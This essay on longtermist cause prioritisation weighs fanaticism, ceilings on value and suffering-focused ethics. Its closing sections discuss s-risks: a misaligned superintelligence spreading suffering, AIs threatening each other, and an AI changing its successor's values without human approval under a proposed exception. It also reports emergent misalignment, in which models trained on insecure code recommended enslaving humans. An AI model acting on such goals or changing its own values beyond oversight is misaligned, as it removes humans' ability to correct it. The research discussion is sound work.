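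One person's work is usually unlikely to determine whether an AI catastrophe is averted or the future is improved. Suppose someone has a 1 in a million chance of being the person who makes such a project succeed. Her expected gain is then a millionth of the project's, but if she is cautious about her own contribution, she scores it at only a trillionth. This applies equally to research on preventing AI takeover and to a campaign for international rules on AI rights or the use of space. If she is cautious enough, she will leave AI altogether for something like mosquito nets or cage-free campaigns.

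This affects what she chooses to work on, but it doesn't make AI a smaller problem, because scale doesn't depend on who provides the solution. Even if humanity could solve each problem completely, difference-making caution wouldn't favour survival. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would make a difference in 20% of cases, while making every surviving future the best feasible one would make a difference in 80%. Solving non-Flourishing would then score 144 times as much as solving non-Surviving, compared with 36 times on expected value and 16 times under caution about the world.

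Both kinds of caution count against projects that might backfire. With this in mind, Clatterbuck speculatively ranks several kinds of work on AI. Governance and evaluations of AI systems look fairly safe to her. A pause in AI development looks riskier because it might let malicious developers get ahead, and building new AI agents looks worse still, despite its potentially high expected value. She also suggests that people who want to be confident of making a difference look for work that does good even if no catastrophe is coming, such as air filtration, which would help in an extinction-level pandemic and is useful without one.

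## Does the worry about fanaticism count against betting on the best futures?

People who don't mind whether they personally make a difference may still think it foolish to risk a good future for a tiny chance of a far better one. This worry about fanaticism counts against some bets on the best futures, but it barely affects the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing, because the probabilities there aren't tiny. A ceiling on how good any future can be would affect the comparison much more. If humanity would come close to that ceiling just by surviving, non-Flourishing would no longer be the larger problem.

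### A utopia or a gamble

In the *Better Futures* essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction. The utopia never spreads beyond the solar system and ends when the Sun dies in about five billion years.

Most people would probably take the utopia, but the gamble is better if value is linear in resources, meaning that twice as many stars, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, implies that value is linear if each star can support the same number of happy lives. Civilisation could reach about 10²² stars, so a utopia around one of them is worth about 10⁻²² of the best future. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ of the best future, which is 10¹⁷ times as much.

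Since the gamble succeeds one time in 100,000, the utopia has the higher expected value as long as it is worth more than 0.00001.

People find some gambles hard to accept even when the probabilities aren't tiny. MacAskill also finds it problematic to give up a common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view, that gamble is worth taking too, because it doubles the expected value.

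### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks excellent because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

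The example leads to a trilemma. Any theory of how good prospects are must accept at least one of these:

- Recklessness: however good a guaranteed outcome is, and however tiny a probability is, that probability of some large enough good is better. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a good, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
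- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with a guaranteed good. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the good always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. One can therefore lower the probability to any level in small steps, increasing the good enough each time to make the new prospect better than the last. If transitivity holds, the final long shot is better than the original guarantee, which is recklessness.

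Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory is also reckless unless there is a ceiling on value. With the risk function r(p) = p² and linear value, a cautious person would turn down the 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size, because she weights that chance at only 1%. Yet she would accept Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble. She weights its 0.001% chance at only 1 in 10 billion, but the prize is 10²² times as good as the utopia. She would refuse the gamble only if her exponent were above 4.4 instead of 2, and someone that cautious would prefer a guaranteed 5 units of value to a coin flip between 100 units and nothing.

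The trilemma is about goods that can grow without limit, but the reachable universe is finite. If each of the devil's trades cut humanity's chance of survival by 0.1% and made civilisation ten times larger, he would run out of stars after 22 trades, when the chance of survival would still be 98%. Bringing that chance down to 0.001% would take about 11,500 trades, each of which could enlarge civilisation by only about 0.44%, and it isn't timid to refuse trades like that.

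Suppose, for example, that the value of a civilisation grows with the fifth root of its size. Value then has no ceiling, and a tenfold increase in size raises it by 58%, so the devil's first 22 trades are worth taking. But the utopia now has 0.00004 times the value of the best future, and the gamble only 0.00001 times. Someone with this view accepts fanaticism in principle but still chooses the utopia over the gamble.

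### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and expected value would favour it even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

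Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat even 1% as zero, their reaction to 1 in 100,000 is weak evidence about what is best.

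He also presents a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. If a tiny chance of an enormous good can never beat a particular guaranteed good, then either it can beat a smaller guaranteed good or it can't beat any.

If the value of a future has a ceiling, the ranking of two prospects can change when both become larger in the same proportion. Suppose a future that contains n common-sense utopias is worth n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. A society a hundredth the size of a utopia should then accept a gamble with a 60% chance of tripling its size and a 40% chance of extinction, because the gamble has an expected value of 0.0175 and staying the same size is worth 0.0099. A full utopia should refuse the same gamble, because the expected value is 0.45 and staying the same size is worth 0.50. Wilkinson thinks gambles with the same structure should get the same verdict.

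If the long shot can't beat any guaranteed good, there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that any good at the higher probability is at least as good as every good at the lower one. An astronomical prize would then be no better than a trivial prize that is imperceptibly more likely.

Wilkinson also objects that, with a ceiling on the total value of the world, the best choice today can depend on events that nobody can now affect, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Their happiness affects how close the world is to the ceiling. People who reject fanaticism may also have to rank two options one way while knowing that learning more about the past would change their ranking, whatever they learned.

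These arguments are strongest against people who already believe, as Wilkinson assumes, that another happy life adds the same value however many others there are. Someone who accepts a ceiling on value denies this, so she can say that the two gambles differ in structure once we measure value correctly. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that this denial is a drawback of her answer. The drawback is real, but she may prefer it to accepting a 99.999% chance of extinction.

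Part of Wilkinson's defence also doesn't apply well to the long-run future. Bradley Monton, another philosopher, argues that people can ignore tiny chances because they don't live long enough for the gains from such bets to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that countless people make decisions that affect the world, so the gains from a shared policy of maximising expected value would eventually outweigh the losses. But humanity can take the gamble on extinction only once, so his reply works only if many other civilisations take similar gambles.

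Fanaticism has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it could give. If two people each held one, whoever learned her prize first would want to swap it for the other's unresolved gamble, however large the prize was. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory must either accept this kind of result or deny the even more obvious principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

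They also show that recklessness leads to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite good beats every finite good. Someone with this view would compare work on AI catastrophe with work on better futures by asking which one raises the chance of infinite value. Neither Surviving nor Flourishing measures that chance, so the 36-to-1 ratio wouldn't help her compare them.

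The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), holds that it is reasonable to set formal decision theory aside when values are huge and it gives bad results. Doing so avoids the gamble without a ceiling or a cut-off. But it undermines any precise estimate of how much more value humanity would gain by solving non-Flourishing, since that estimate applies the same theory to the same huge values.

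### Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.01%, humanity would ignore the 0.001% chance of a near-best future and choose the utopia.

The simplest version of the rule, which ignores every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, doesn't work. Every future has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail, so we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, then ignores those at each end whose combined probability is below the cut-off, except to break ties.

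Tail discounting would block Pettigrew's argument for extinction. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, it would exclude both the long happy and the long miserable future from his model. That would leave only extinction and the mediocre future, which is better than extinction.

But ignoring small probabilities can also remove the reason to prevent extinction. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, eliminating it matters only as a tie-breaker, even though doing so would save about 80,000 people alive today in expectation.

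When the total risk is large, whether a small reduction counts depends on how someone applies tail discounting. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.999%. If she applies tail discounting to how good the world will be, she still counts the reduction, because both figures are far above the cut-off. If she applies it to the difference she makes, she ignores the project, because its chance of preventing extinction is only 1 in 100,000. Everyone else who applied it this way would ignore similar projects too, even if 20,000 of them would together eliminate the risk.

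The same is true of work on Flourishing. Suppose someone's work raises the chance of the best feasible future from 8% to 8.001%. The work counts if the cut-off applies to the overall chance of that future, but not if it applies to the 0.001% chance that the work makes the difference. The rule therefore favours averting catastrophe only if the chance of the best futures falls below the cut-off and the chance of catastrophe doesn't.

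Any particular cut-off is also hard to defend. If it is just above 0.001% and value has no ceiling, humanity should refuse any gamble with a 0.001% chance of success, but should give up any utopia, however good, for a 0.0011% chance of something good enough. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. Nobody can estimate the probability of a near-best future precisely enough to tell which side of the cut-off it is on.

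The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities because people can't calculate exactly. He says any practical rule must allow a margin of error, and since we already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability close to zero. Wilkinson answers that a rule for ignoring probabilities close to zero would need its own margin of error, and so would the next rule, until we could ignore everything. Smith's argument justifies imprecision when people can't do better, but it doesn't show that small chances have no value.

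### Is improving the future a long shot?

The participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who preferred to aim for very good futures also asked whether aiming for near-best ones resembles fanaticism. The answer depends on how likely the best futures are, and they aren't very unlikely on the usual estimates. If a Flourishing of 0.10 comes from a one in ten chance of the best feasible future, humanity has an 8% chance of reaching it, which is too high for any sensible cut-off for small probabilities to exclude.

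The 36-to-1 ratio also excludes the very best but least likely futures, because Forethought caps Flourishing at the best feasible future, at the 99.99th centile. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on Dyson-style hopes of infinite value, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose work inspired the positronium example.

If a complete solution to non-Flourishing is very unlikely, a project's expected gain must come from partial progress, which need not involve the best futures. For example, it would not be fanatical to raise the value of every surviving future from 0.10 to 0.125.

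Fanaticism is a fair complaint if nearly all of a project's expected gain comes from a tiny chance of an astronomical future. Suppose someone would spend a budget on a 1 in 10 million chance of steering humanity to 10²² well-used stars rather than on a 10% chance of securing a common-sense utopia. She is assuming that value grows in proportion to the number of well-used stars and that she can estimate the tiny probability. Critics can reasonably challenge either assumption, but these challenges don't apply to work that would also improve ordinary futures.

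### What a ceiling does to the two problems

A ceiling on value explains why someone might refuse both the 0.001% gamble and the 10% one. Once humanity has a common-sense utopia, there may be little left to gain. For example, later lives might add less because they closely resemble earlier ones.

The table compares the two problems, assuming that Surviving is 0.80 and every surviving future is a common-sense utopia. The second column gives the smallest chance of the best feasible future that would justify risking extinction.

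| Value of the utopia | Chance needed to gamble | Gain from solving non-Surviving | Gain from solving non-Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.000002 | 0.80 | 400,000 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If the utopia is worth 0.80, solving either problem gains 0.16 and the 36-to-1 ratio becomes 1 to 1. MacAskill thinks that people who believe in a ceiling do so because of common-sense intuitions about cases like the utopia, and that they should put the utopia more than halfway to the ceiling. That would bring the ratio down to 4 to 1 or less.

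In a comment on Forethought's essay, MacAskill put the risk of existential catastrophe a little below the illustrative 20%. He would therefore consider non-Flourishing the slightly larger problem even if Flourishing were at 0.80.

Someone can refuse a fanatical gamble without valuing the utopia anywhere near 0.80. Turning down the 0.001% chance commits her only to valuing it at more than 0.00001, and at that value the ratio is still 400,000. The two problems are equal only if she would also refuse a 79% chance of the best feasible future, and thinks that using all 10²² stars as well as possible would be only a quarter better than using one. Some people do think this, but the worry about tiny probabilities is not a reason to think it.

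The utopia may also seem close to perfect because people compare it with the present. As Moorhouse stressed in the 2026 discussion, a future can be far better than today's world and still be worth only 10⁻⁵ as much as the best one. This weakens the intuition as evidence for a ceiling, though it doesn't explain why the gamble still seems wrong to people who keep the scale in mind.

A low ceiling leads to extreme caution in other cases too. Beckstead and Thomas describe two coin flips. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first flip is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

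The 1-to-1 ratio also depends on survival leading to a common-sense utopia. Suppose only half of surviving futures get that far and the rest are worth almost nothing. Flourishing is then 0.40, and solving non-Flourishing gains 0.48 while solving non-Surviving gains 0.08, a ratio of 6 to 1. Two thirds of the 0.48 comes from turning the poor futures into common-sense utopias. For people who accept a low ceiling, work on Flourishing is mainly about making a decent future more likely, and less about making it as good as possible.

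### Where does the ceiling apply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a ceiling makes good futures easy to reach. Their replies depend on what the ceiling applies to and how it treats good and bad things.

Suppose first that the ceiling is on the value of the whole universe. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of value, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a change even a curved value function is almost linear. Under the formula n/(n + 1), if there are 10³⁰ common-sense utopias elsewhere, one more adds about 10⁻⁶⁰ to the value of the universe, and 10²² more add about 10⁻³⁸. The single utopia is then worth only 10⁻²² of what humanity could achieve, the same fraction as under linear value.

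This reply works for someone who is sure that the universe contains a great deal of value elsewhere, or if the ceiling is so high that a single utopia would be far below it. But most people have no idea how much life there is. Forethought thinks the odds are about even that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did, and nobody knows much about the rest.

If the ceiling is low, this uncertainty reverses the result. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a million chance that the universe is otherwise empty. In that case, one utopia adds 0.5 and 10²² of them add almost 1. Even divided by a million, these gains are far larger than anything humanity could add to a full universe. Her choice therefore depends on the empty case, where the single utopia is again worth about half as much as the best future.

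A ceiling can thus bring back the long shots that it was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that someone faked the records of a happy past. Its people can either help everyone alive or choose an option that helps only a few, and only if the records are fake. With a low enough ceiling, the second option can be better, because extra benefits hardly matter if the past was as good as it seems. The reply fails against someone who thinks there is a fair chance that the universe is empty, since she isn't relying on a long shot.

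She could avoid the question of aliens by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this violates stochastic dominance, as difference-making caution did in the coin example. With a ceiling of 15 on the good one does, option A still scores 10 and option B scores 7.5, even though B gives the better prospect for the world. Beckstead and Thomas agree that the objection applies to timid views in general.

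This objection succeeds against anyone who wants the universe to be as good as possible. It is weaker against someone who cares specifically about how humanity's history turns out, and who would care just as much if aliens were thriving elsewhere. But that person is comparing futures by a more partial standard than Forethought's, which measures how much value life from Earth adds to the universe.

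A ceiling also needs a rule for futures that contain both good and bad things. One option is to limit the total good and the total bad separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that one bad part in 10²² could then spoil a future. Suppose the formula n/(n + 1) applies to both totals, and a civilisation uses 10²² star systems well, except for one that is full of suffering. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so the future is worth about half as much as it would be without the suffering. If bad things count four times as much as good things, the future is worth about −1, which is worse than extinction.

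The result would be even harsher if badness had no limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that it has one, since another year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less just because many came before it. Without a limit, if one star in a million were full of suffering, those 10¹⁶ star systems of misery would outweigh a good that can never exceed 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply is convincing here. A very large civilisation is likely to contain some serious suffering, so a ceiling on the value of goods doesn't put its future close to 1. Flourishing could be low even if nearly everyone lived wonderfully. The main way to raise it would be to prevent small pockets of suffering, which would be negligible in so large a future if value were linear.

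The other option is to subtract the bad from the good first, then limit the net total. One miserable star system among 10²² good ones then makes almost no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this approach can favour extinction. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good civilisation across 10²² stars and a 20% chance of a bad one across 10¹⁹. On a linear view, survival is clearly better, even if bads count ten times as much, because the good civilisation would be a thousand times larger. But if net value can't rise above 1 and can fall to −10, survival has an expected value of 0.80 − 2.00 = −1.20, so extinction is better.

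The reply depends on the lower limit being further from zero than the upper one. With a lower limit of −1, survival in the same example is worth 0.60. But a lower limit that close to zero leads to reckless choices about terrible futures. A 10% chance of misery across a million star systems would be worse than a 9.9% chance of misery across 10²² star systems, because both outcomes are already almost as bad as a future can be. Someone who wants to avoid that ranking must set the lower limit much further from zero than the upper one, and then a modest chance of dystopia can outweigh a likely utopia.

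## Should preventing suffering count for more than creating happiness?

If suffering counts for more than happiness, a modest chance of dystopia can outweigh a likely utopia, even without a ceiling on value. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. They all make preventing dystopia more important relative to preventing extinction or creating a utopia. Survival is still worth a great deal under the milder views, but the strongest ones imply that neither survival nor utopia has any value of its own.

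### When survival stops being worthwhile

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 95% chance of a large, happy future and a 5% chance of an equally large future of equally intense misery. If the happy future is worth 100 and suffering counts the same as happiness, the miserable one is worth −100 and survival has an expected value of 90. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the expected value is 95 − 5w, so survival is better than extinction as long as w is below 19.

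MacAskill's personal estimate is that suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which puts the value of survival between 75 and 45. Both values are well above zero, but at a weight of 10, survival is worth only half as much as it is on equal weights. His estimate allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, so it is partly a compromise between people who weigh the two equally and people who give suffering far more weight.

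If suffering is given a weight of w, survival is worse than extinction when the chance of misery is more than 1/(1 + w). This threshold is 20% at a weight of 4, about 9% at a weight of 10 and about 1% at a weight of 100.

The extra weight on suffering has nothing to do with uncertainty. Suppose we knew for certain that 95% of future people would be happy and 5% would be as miserable as the others were happy. With a weight of 4 on suffering, this future is worth 75, the same as the gamble. Someone who is cautious about risk but gives suffering no extra weight would prefer the certain mixture. With the risk function r(p) = p², she would score it at 90 and the gamble at 80.5.

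### A higher fixed weight

The mildest suffering-focused view is that enough happiness can always make up for suffering, but that it takes more than an equal amount. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, supports this by asking how much time in the worst possible suffering people would accept in return for ten years of the greatest possible happiness, if the alternative were to feel neither. Many people would refuse outright. Vinding thinks those who would accept a full day of such suffering are among the most willing, and even they want 3,650 days of happiness for one of suffering.

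This could mean that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest happiness, rather than that suffering matters more at the same intensity. Vinding quotes Adam Smith, who said that little can be added to the happiness of someone who is healthy, free of debt and has a clear conscience, but much can be taken away. Either explanation makes a future of extreme misery very bad. If a day of such misery cancels 3,650 days of bliss, then a chance of about 1 in 3,650 of that future would make survival worse than extinction, even if the future would otherwise be blissful. But these trade-offs reflect what human brains can feel, and future minds might be capable of much greater happiness.

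*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) offers another argument for giving extra weight to preventing suffering. In its thought experiment, a thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but you could release a gas that would make them euphoric until they die. Doing so seems nice but not urgent. By contrast, turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible.

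Critics can answer that we are biased towards leaving things as they are. If the monks were already euphoric, taking that away might seem like a loss. The Center accepts that this weakens the intuition but thinks the monks would still be perfectly fine without euphoria.

The Center also argues that as a population grows, extra happiness matters less but extra suffering matters just as much. Most people would prefer ten billion perfectly happy people to a billion times as many whose lives are good overall but include some strong suffering. If the Center is right, suffering should get more weight relative to happiness the larger the future is. Suppose the value of happiness grows with the square root of a civilisation's size, while the badness of suffering grows in direct proportion to it. If the two count equally at today's size, suffering will count 19 times as much as happiness in a civilisation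 361 times as large.

The main difficulty with giving suffering a fixed extra weight is choosing the weight. Happiness and suffering have no natural units, so people who disagree about the weight may really disagree about which experiences are equally intense.

### Extreme suffering comes first

Under a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, in which later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Vinding imagines a future with 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the other 10²⁴ suffer extremely. Under a lexical view, this future is bad however many happy people there are. If suffering instead had a fixed weight, it would have to count about 100 million times as much as happiness to make this future bad.

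Vinding and Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, have put the threshold at suffering so intense that the person can't consent to it, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds*. People suffering this much will give up anything to make it stop. If they think nothing could compensate them, it is hard to see what entitles others to say that strangers' happiness could.

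However, people can judge the same experience differently at different times. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or be tortured for a week and then have forty years of bliss. Some people would choose the torture and might still think it was worth it after a few blissful years, but during the torture they would almost certainly disagree.

The Center replies that accepting suffering for yourself differs from imposing it on someone else. You might gladly cross hot sand for a swim. But suppose you controlled a computer that could create conscious experiences. It is much less clear that you should use 10% of it for moments of burning feet and 90% for unconnected moments of pleasant swimming. This is a good reason not to assume that people's choices for themselves show how we should treat others, but it doesn't show that the exchange rate is infinite.

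*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) sets out the best-known objection, the continuum argument. For any period of suffering, a slightly milder kind seems worse if it lasts long enough. Repeating this step leads from torture to mild discomfort, so mild discomfort that lasts long enough must be worse than torture.

Vinding (2020) answers in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* that a lexical view doesn't need a sharp jump between neighbouring kinds of suffering. Suppose the badness of mild pain can never add up to more than 10. One case of moderate pain has a badness of 6, but many cases can add up to 30. One case of severe pain has a badness of 15. Enough mild pain is then worse than one moderate pain, and enough moderate pain is worse than one severe pain, but no amount of mild pain is worse than one severe pain. The continuum argument fails because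 no amount of mild pain is worse than a large enough amount of moderate pain.

This answer is consistent, but it limits how bad mild and moderate pain can be in total. Once there is a lot of mild pain in the world, preventing another billion cases would hardly matter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) holds instead, in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, that enough tiny harms do outweigh a torture.

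Critics also say that people favour lexical views because they can't grasp how much mild discomfort a vast number of people would feel. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, responds that people also fail to grasp how intense extreme suffering is. Both errors are plausible, so neither side can rely on intuition alone. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views*, which discusses good lives instead of suffering, argues that people who reject lexical views face a similar problem, because they must either accept that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones or give up many comparisons between populations.

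Uncertainty creates a harder problem, because almost anything a government does slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer extremely. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, or for any chance of it, the tiniest increase in that chance would outweigh every benefit. Ignoring tiny probabilities avoids this, but the cut-off would be as arbitrary as it was for fanaticism.

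### Only suffering counts

Absolute negative utilitarianism gives happiness no value of its own. The best argument for it is that happiness may just be the absence of suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people seek pleasure because they crave it, and craving is a form of dissatisfaction. Pleasure can relieve the craving, but so can deep meditation or absorption in a task. On this view, a person who wants nothing about her experience to change has no problem that needs solving.

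Many people think a world of mere contentment, without love, adventure or achievement, would be dull. The Center replies that it seems dull only from outside, since nobody living in it would be bored. But people also care about what they do with their lives, and the Center accepts that this may matter morally. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that contentment is good than that joy adds nothing to it.

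The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that its supporters should want to destroy the world, because an empty world contains no suffering. In the *Discussion Thread*, one person asked why those who expect a bad future don't work to make extinction more likely. Someone answered that this would be hard to do without lying or killing people. The next commenter pointed out that people who expect a bad future could still persuade others to stop working to prevent extinction, which wouldn't require lying or killing.

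*Short Review on Part I*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people can combine a duty to reduce suffering with duties not to kill and to respect others' choices, as the philosophers Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld do. Violence would also turn people against the cause. These are good reasons not to try to end humanity. But they concern what people should do, so the pure view still implies that a painless extinction would be no loss in itself.

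### No reason to create happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, we have a strong reason not to create miserable people but no comparable reason to create happy ones, even if happiness matters as much as suffering in the lives of people who will exist whatever we do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two planets. You could fly to one and rescue 1,000 people from misery, or to the other, which is empty, and create a million happy people. Many would choose the rescue. But hardly anyone would create a million miserable people to keep 1,000 existing people from becoming miserable. So preventing misery seems just as important for people who don't exist yet as for those who do, while creating happiness for them seems less important.

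David Benatar explains the difference by claiming that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that being born is always a harm and that it is always better not to create anyone. Vinding notes that one can accept the difference without accepting Benatar's conclusions.

The usual objection is that neutrality leads to contradictions. Suppose parents could have a fairly happy child, a different and very happy child, or no child. If adding either child is exactly as good as adding none, then adding one child is exactly as good as adding the other. Yet having the very happy child seems better. A defender could say that a happy life and no life can't be compared precisely, so neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. But that makes it harder to say how much anything is worth, and therefore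 harder to measure the scale of a problem.

This view makes a large difference to the example of happiness and misery. Even if suffering gets no extra weight, the happy future is worth 0 and the miserable one is still worth −100, so survival has an expected value of −5. Extinction would still be terrible for the people alive today, but they are very few compared with those who might live in a large future.

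### Which risks to work on

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering could occur even in a future that isn't bad overall. If 99% of an enormous population were happy and 1% suffered greatly, the total suffering could still be vast.

Lukas Gloor argues that someone who gives suffering enough priority should focus mainly on reducing s-risks rather than creating a utopia. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's world continues forever on one planet and a 10% chance that misery spreads through space. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the chance of the second by one percentage point. Tobias Baumann also thinks s-risks should be the focus, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's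 *A Misconception about Reducing Suffering*.

The priority needed to make preventing suffering the main concern depends on how good one expects the future to be. Gloor very roughly estimates that extreme suffering must count about 100 times as much as extreme happiness, far more than MacAskill's 4 to 10. His figure is higher than 19 because he thinks very good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a civilisation would create a wonderful future on purpose, whereas an extremely bad one requires things to go wrong in very specific ways.

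For people above that threshold, preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war looks unpromising, because humanity can't spread suffering through space if it dies out. But Gloor thinks such a catastrophe is 80% to 90% likely only to delay space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Their civilisation might have worse values or more conflict than ours, which is a reason to prevent the catastrophe even for someone who cares only about suffering. He still tentatively concludes that, on these views, preventing such catastrophes does slightly more harm than good.

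He doesn't recommend making extinction more likely. Most people want humanity to survive, and those who care most about suffering can achieve more by cooperating with them. They can look for ways to remove the suffering from a future while keeping everything good in it.

### How AI alignment affects s-risks

Extinction caused by AI is different because the AI would still be there afterwards. A misaligned superintelligence could settle space to pursue its own goals and cause suffering in the process. It might run vast numbers of worker programs that can suffer, or simulate the evolution of life in enough detail to create conscious animals. Several powerful AI systems might also fight, or threaten to create suffering to achieve their goals.

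Alignment could prevent much of this. An AI that cared about suffering would run fewer simulations, or use slightly less efficient programs that were less likely to suffer. Alignment work could therefore reduce both extinction risk and s-risks, so people who disagree about how much extinction matters may still support it.

But alignment work could also raise s-risks if it produces AI that is almost aligned. Gloor describes several ways for this to happen:

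- The AI might faithfully serve people who are cruel, or who hate some group.
- Its makers might give it a definition of suffering that leaves out some minds, such as simple digital ones, and then be unable to correct it.
- An AI with the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible might create enormous numbers of minds that aren't happy.
- A rival AI might threaten to create suffering because it knows that the aligned AI wants to prevent it. An AI that didn't care about suffering would give the rival no reason to make this threat.

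Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI has a 2% chance of leading to a dystopia, almost aligned AI a 20% chance and fully aligned AI none. If alignment work lowers the chance of misaligned AI by 10 percentage points, and fully aligned AI replaces it, the chance of dystopia falls by 0.2 percentage points. If one of those ten points goes to almost aligned AI instead, the chance of dystopia doesn't change, and if two do, it rises by 0.2 points.

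Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering if it pays little attention to these dangers, and very good if it takes them into account. He favours AI systems that people can still correct, and thinks early ones shouldn't pursue a complete account of human values. He also supports policies that keep developers from racing one another.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, shows how a sensible safety rule could stop an AI from making threats less harmful. An AI could make them less harmful with a surrogate goal, by designing its successor to care slightly more about something new, such as keeping a worthless object intact, so that enemies threaten the object instead of threatening to cause suffering. But developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who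 could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case.

### Work on s-risks in 2025 and 2026

The field is small, and some of its leading researchers now doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their work. In January 2025, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had long focused on s-risks. He explained in the announcement that he had become increasingly convinced that researchers are "clueless" about whether their efforts reduce total suffering or increase it (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The Center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

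The new leaders, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that it is hard to be confident about work on s-risks, partly because the outcomes it aims to prevent are so unlikely, but they decided to continue. After six months as interim research director, Taylor (2025) announced in *Summer Update 2025* that she would leave for Forethought at the end of August because she expected to do more good through other work on the long-run future.

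Clifton and three colleagues also wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a paper that appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview*. It proposes setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest, which favours helping people and animals in the near term. Clifton moved partly into funding work on animal welfare.

Since then, the Center has looked for work that seems helpful despite the uncertainty. One project studies malicious "personas", or patterns of character, in language models. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that some also recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. This behaviour appeared in up to half of cases.

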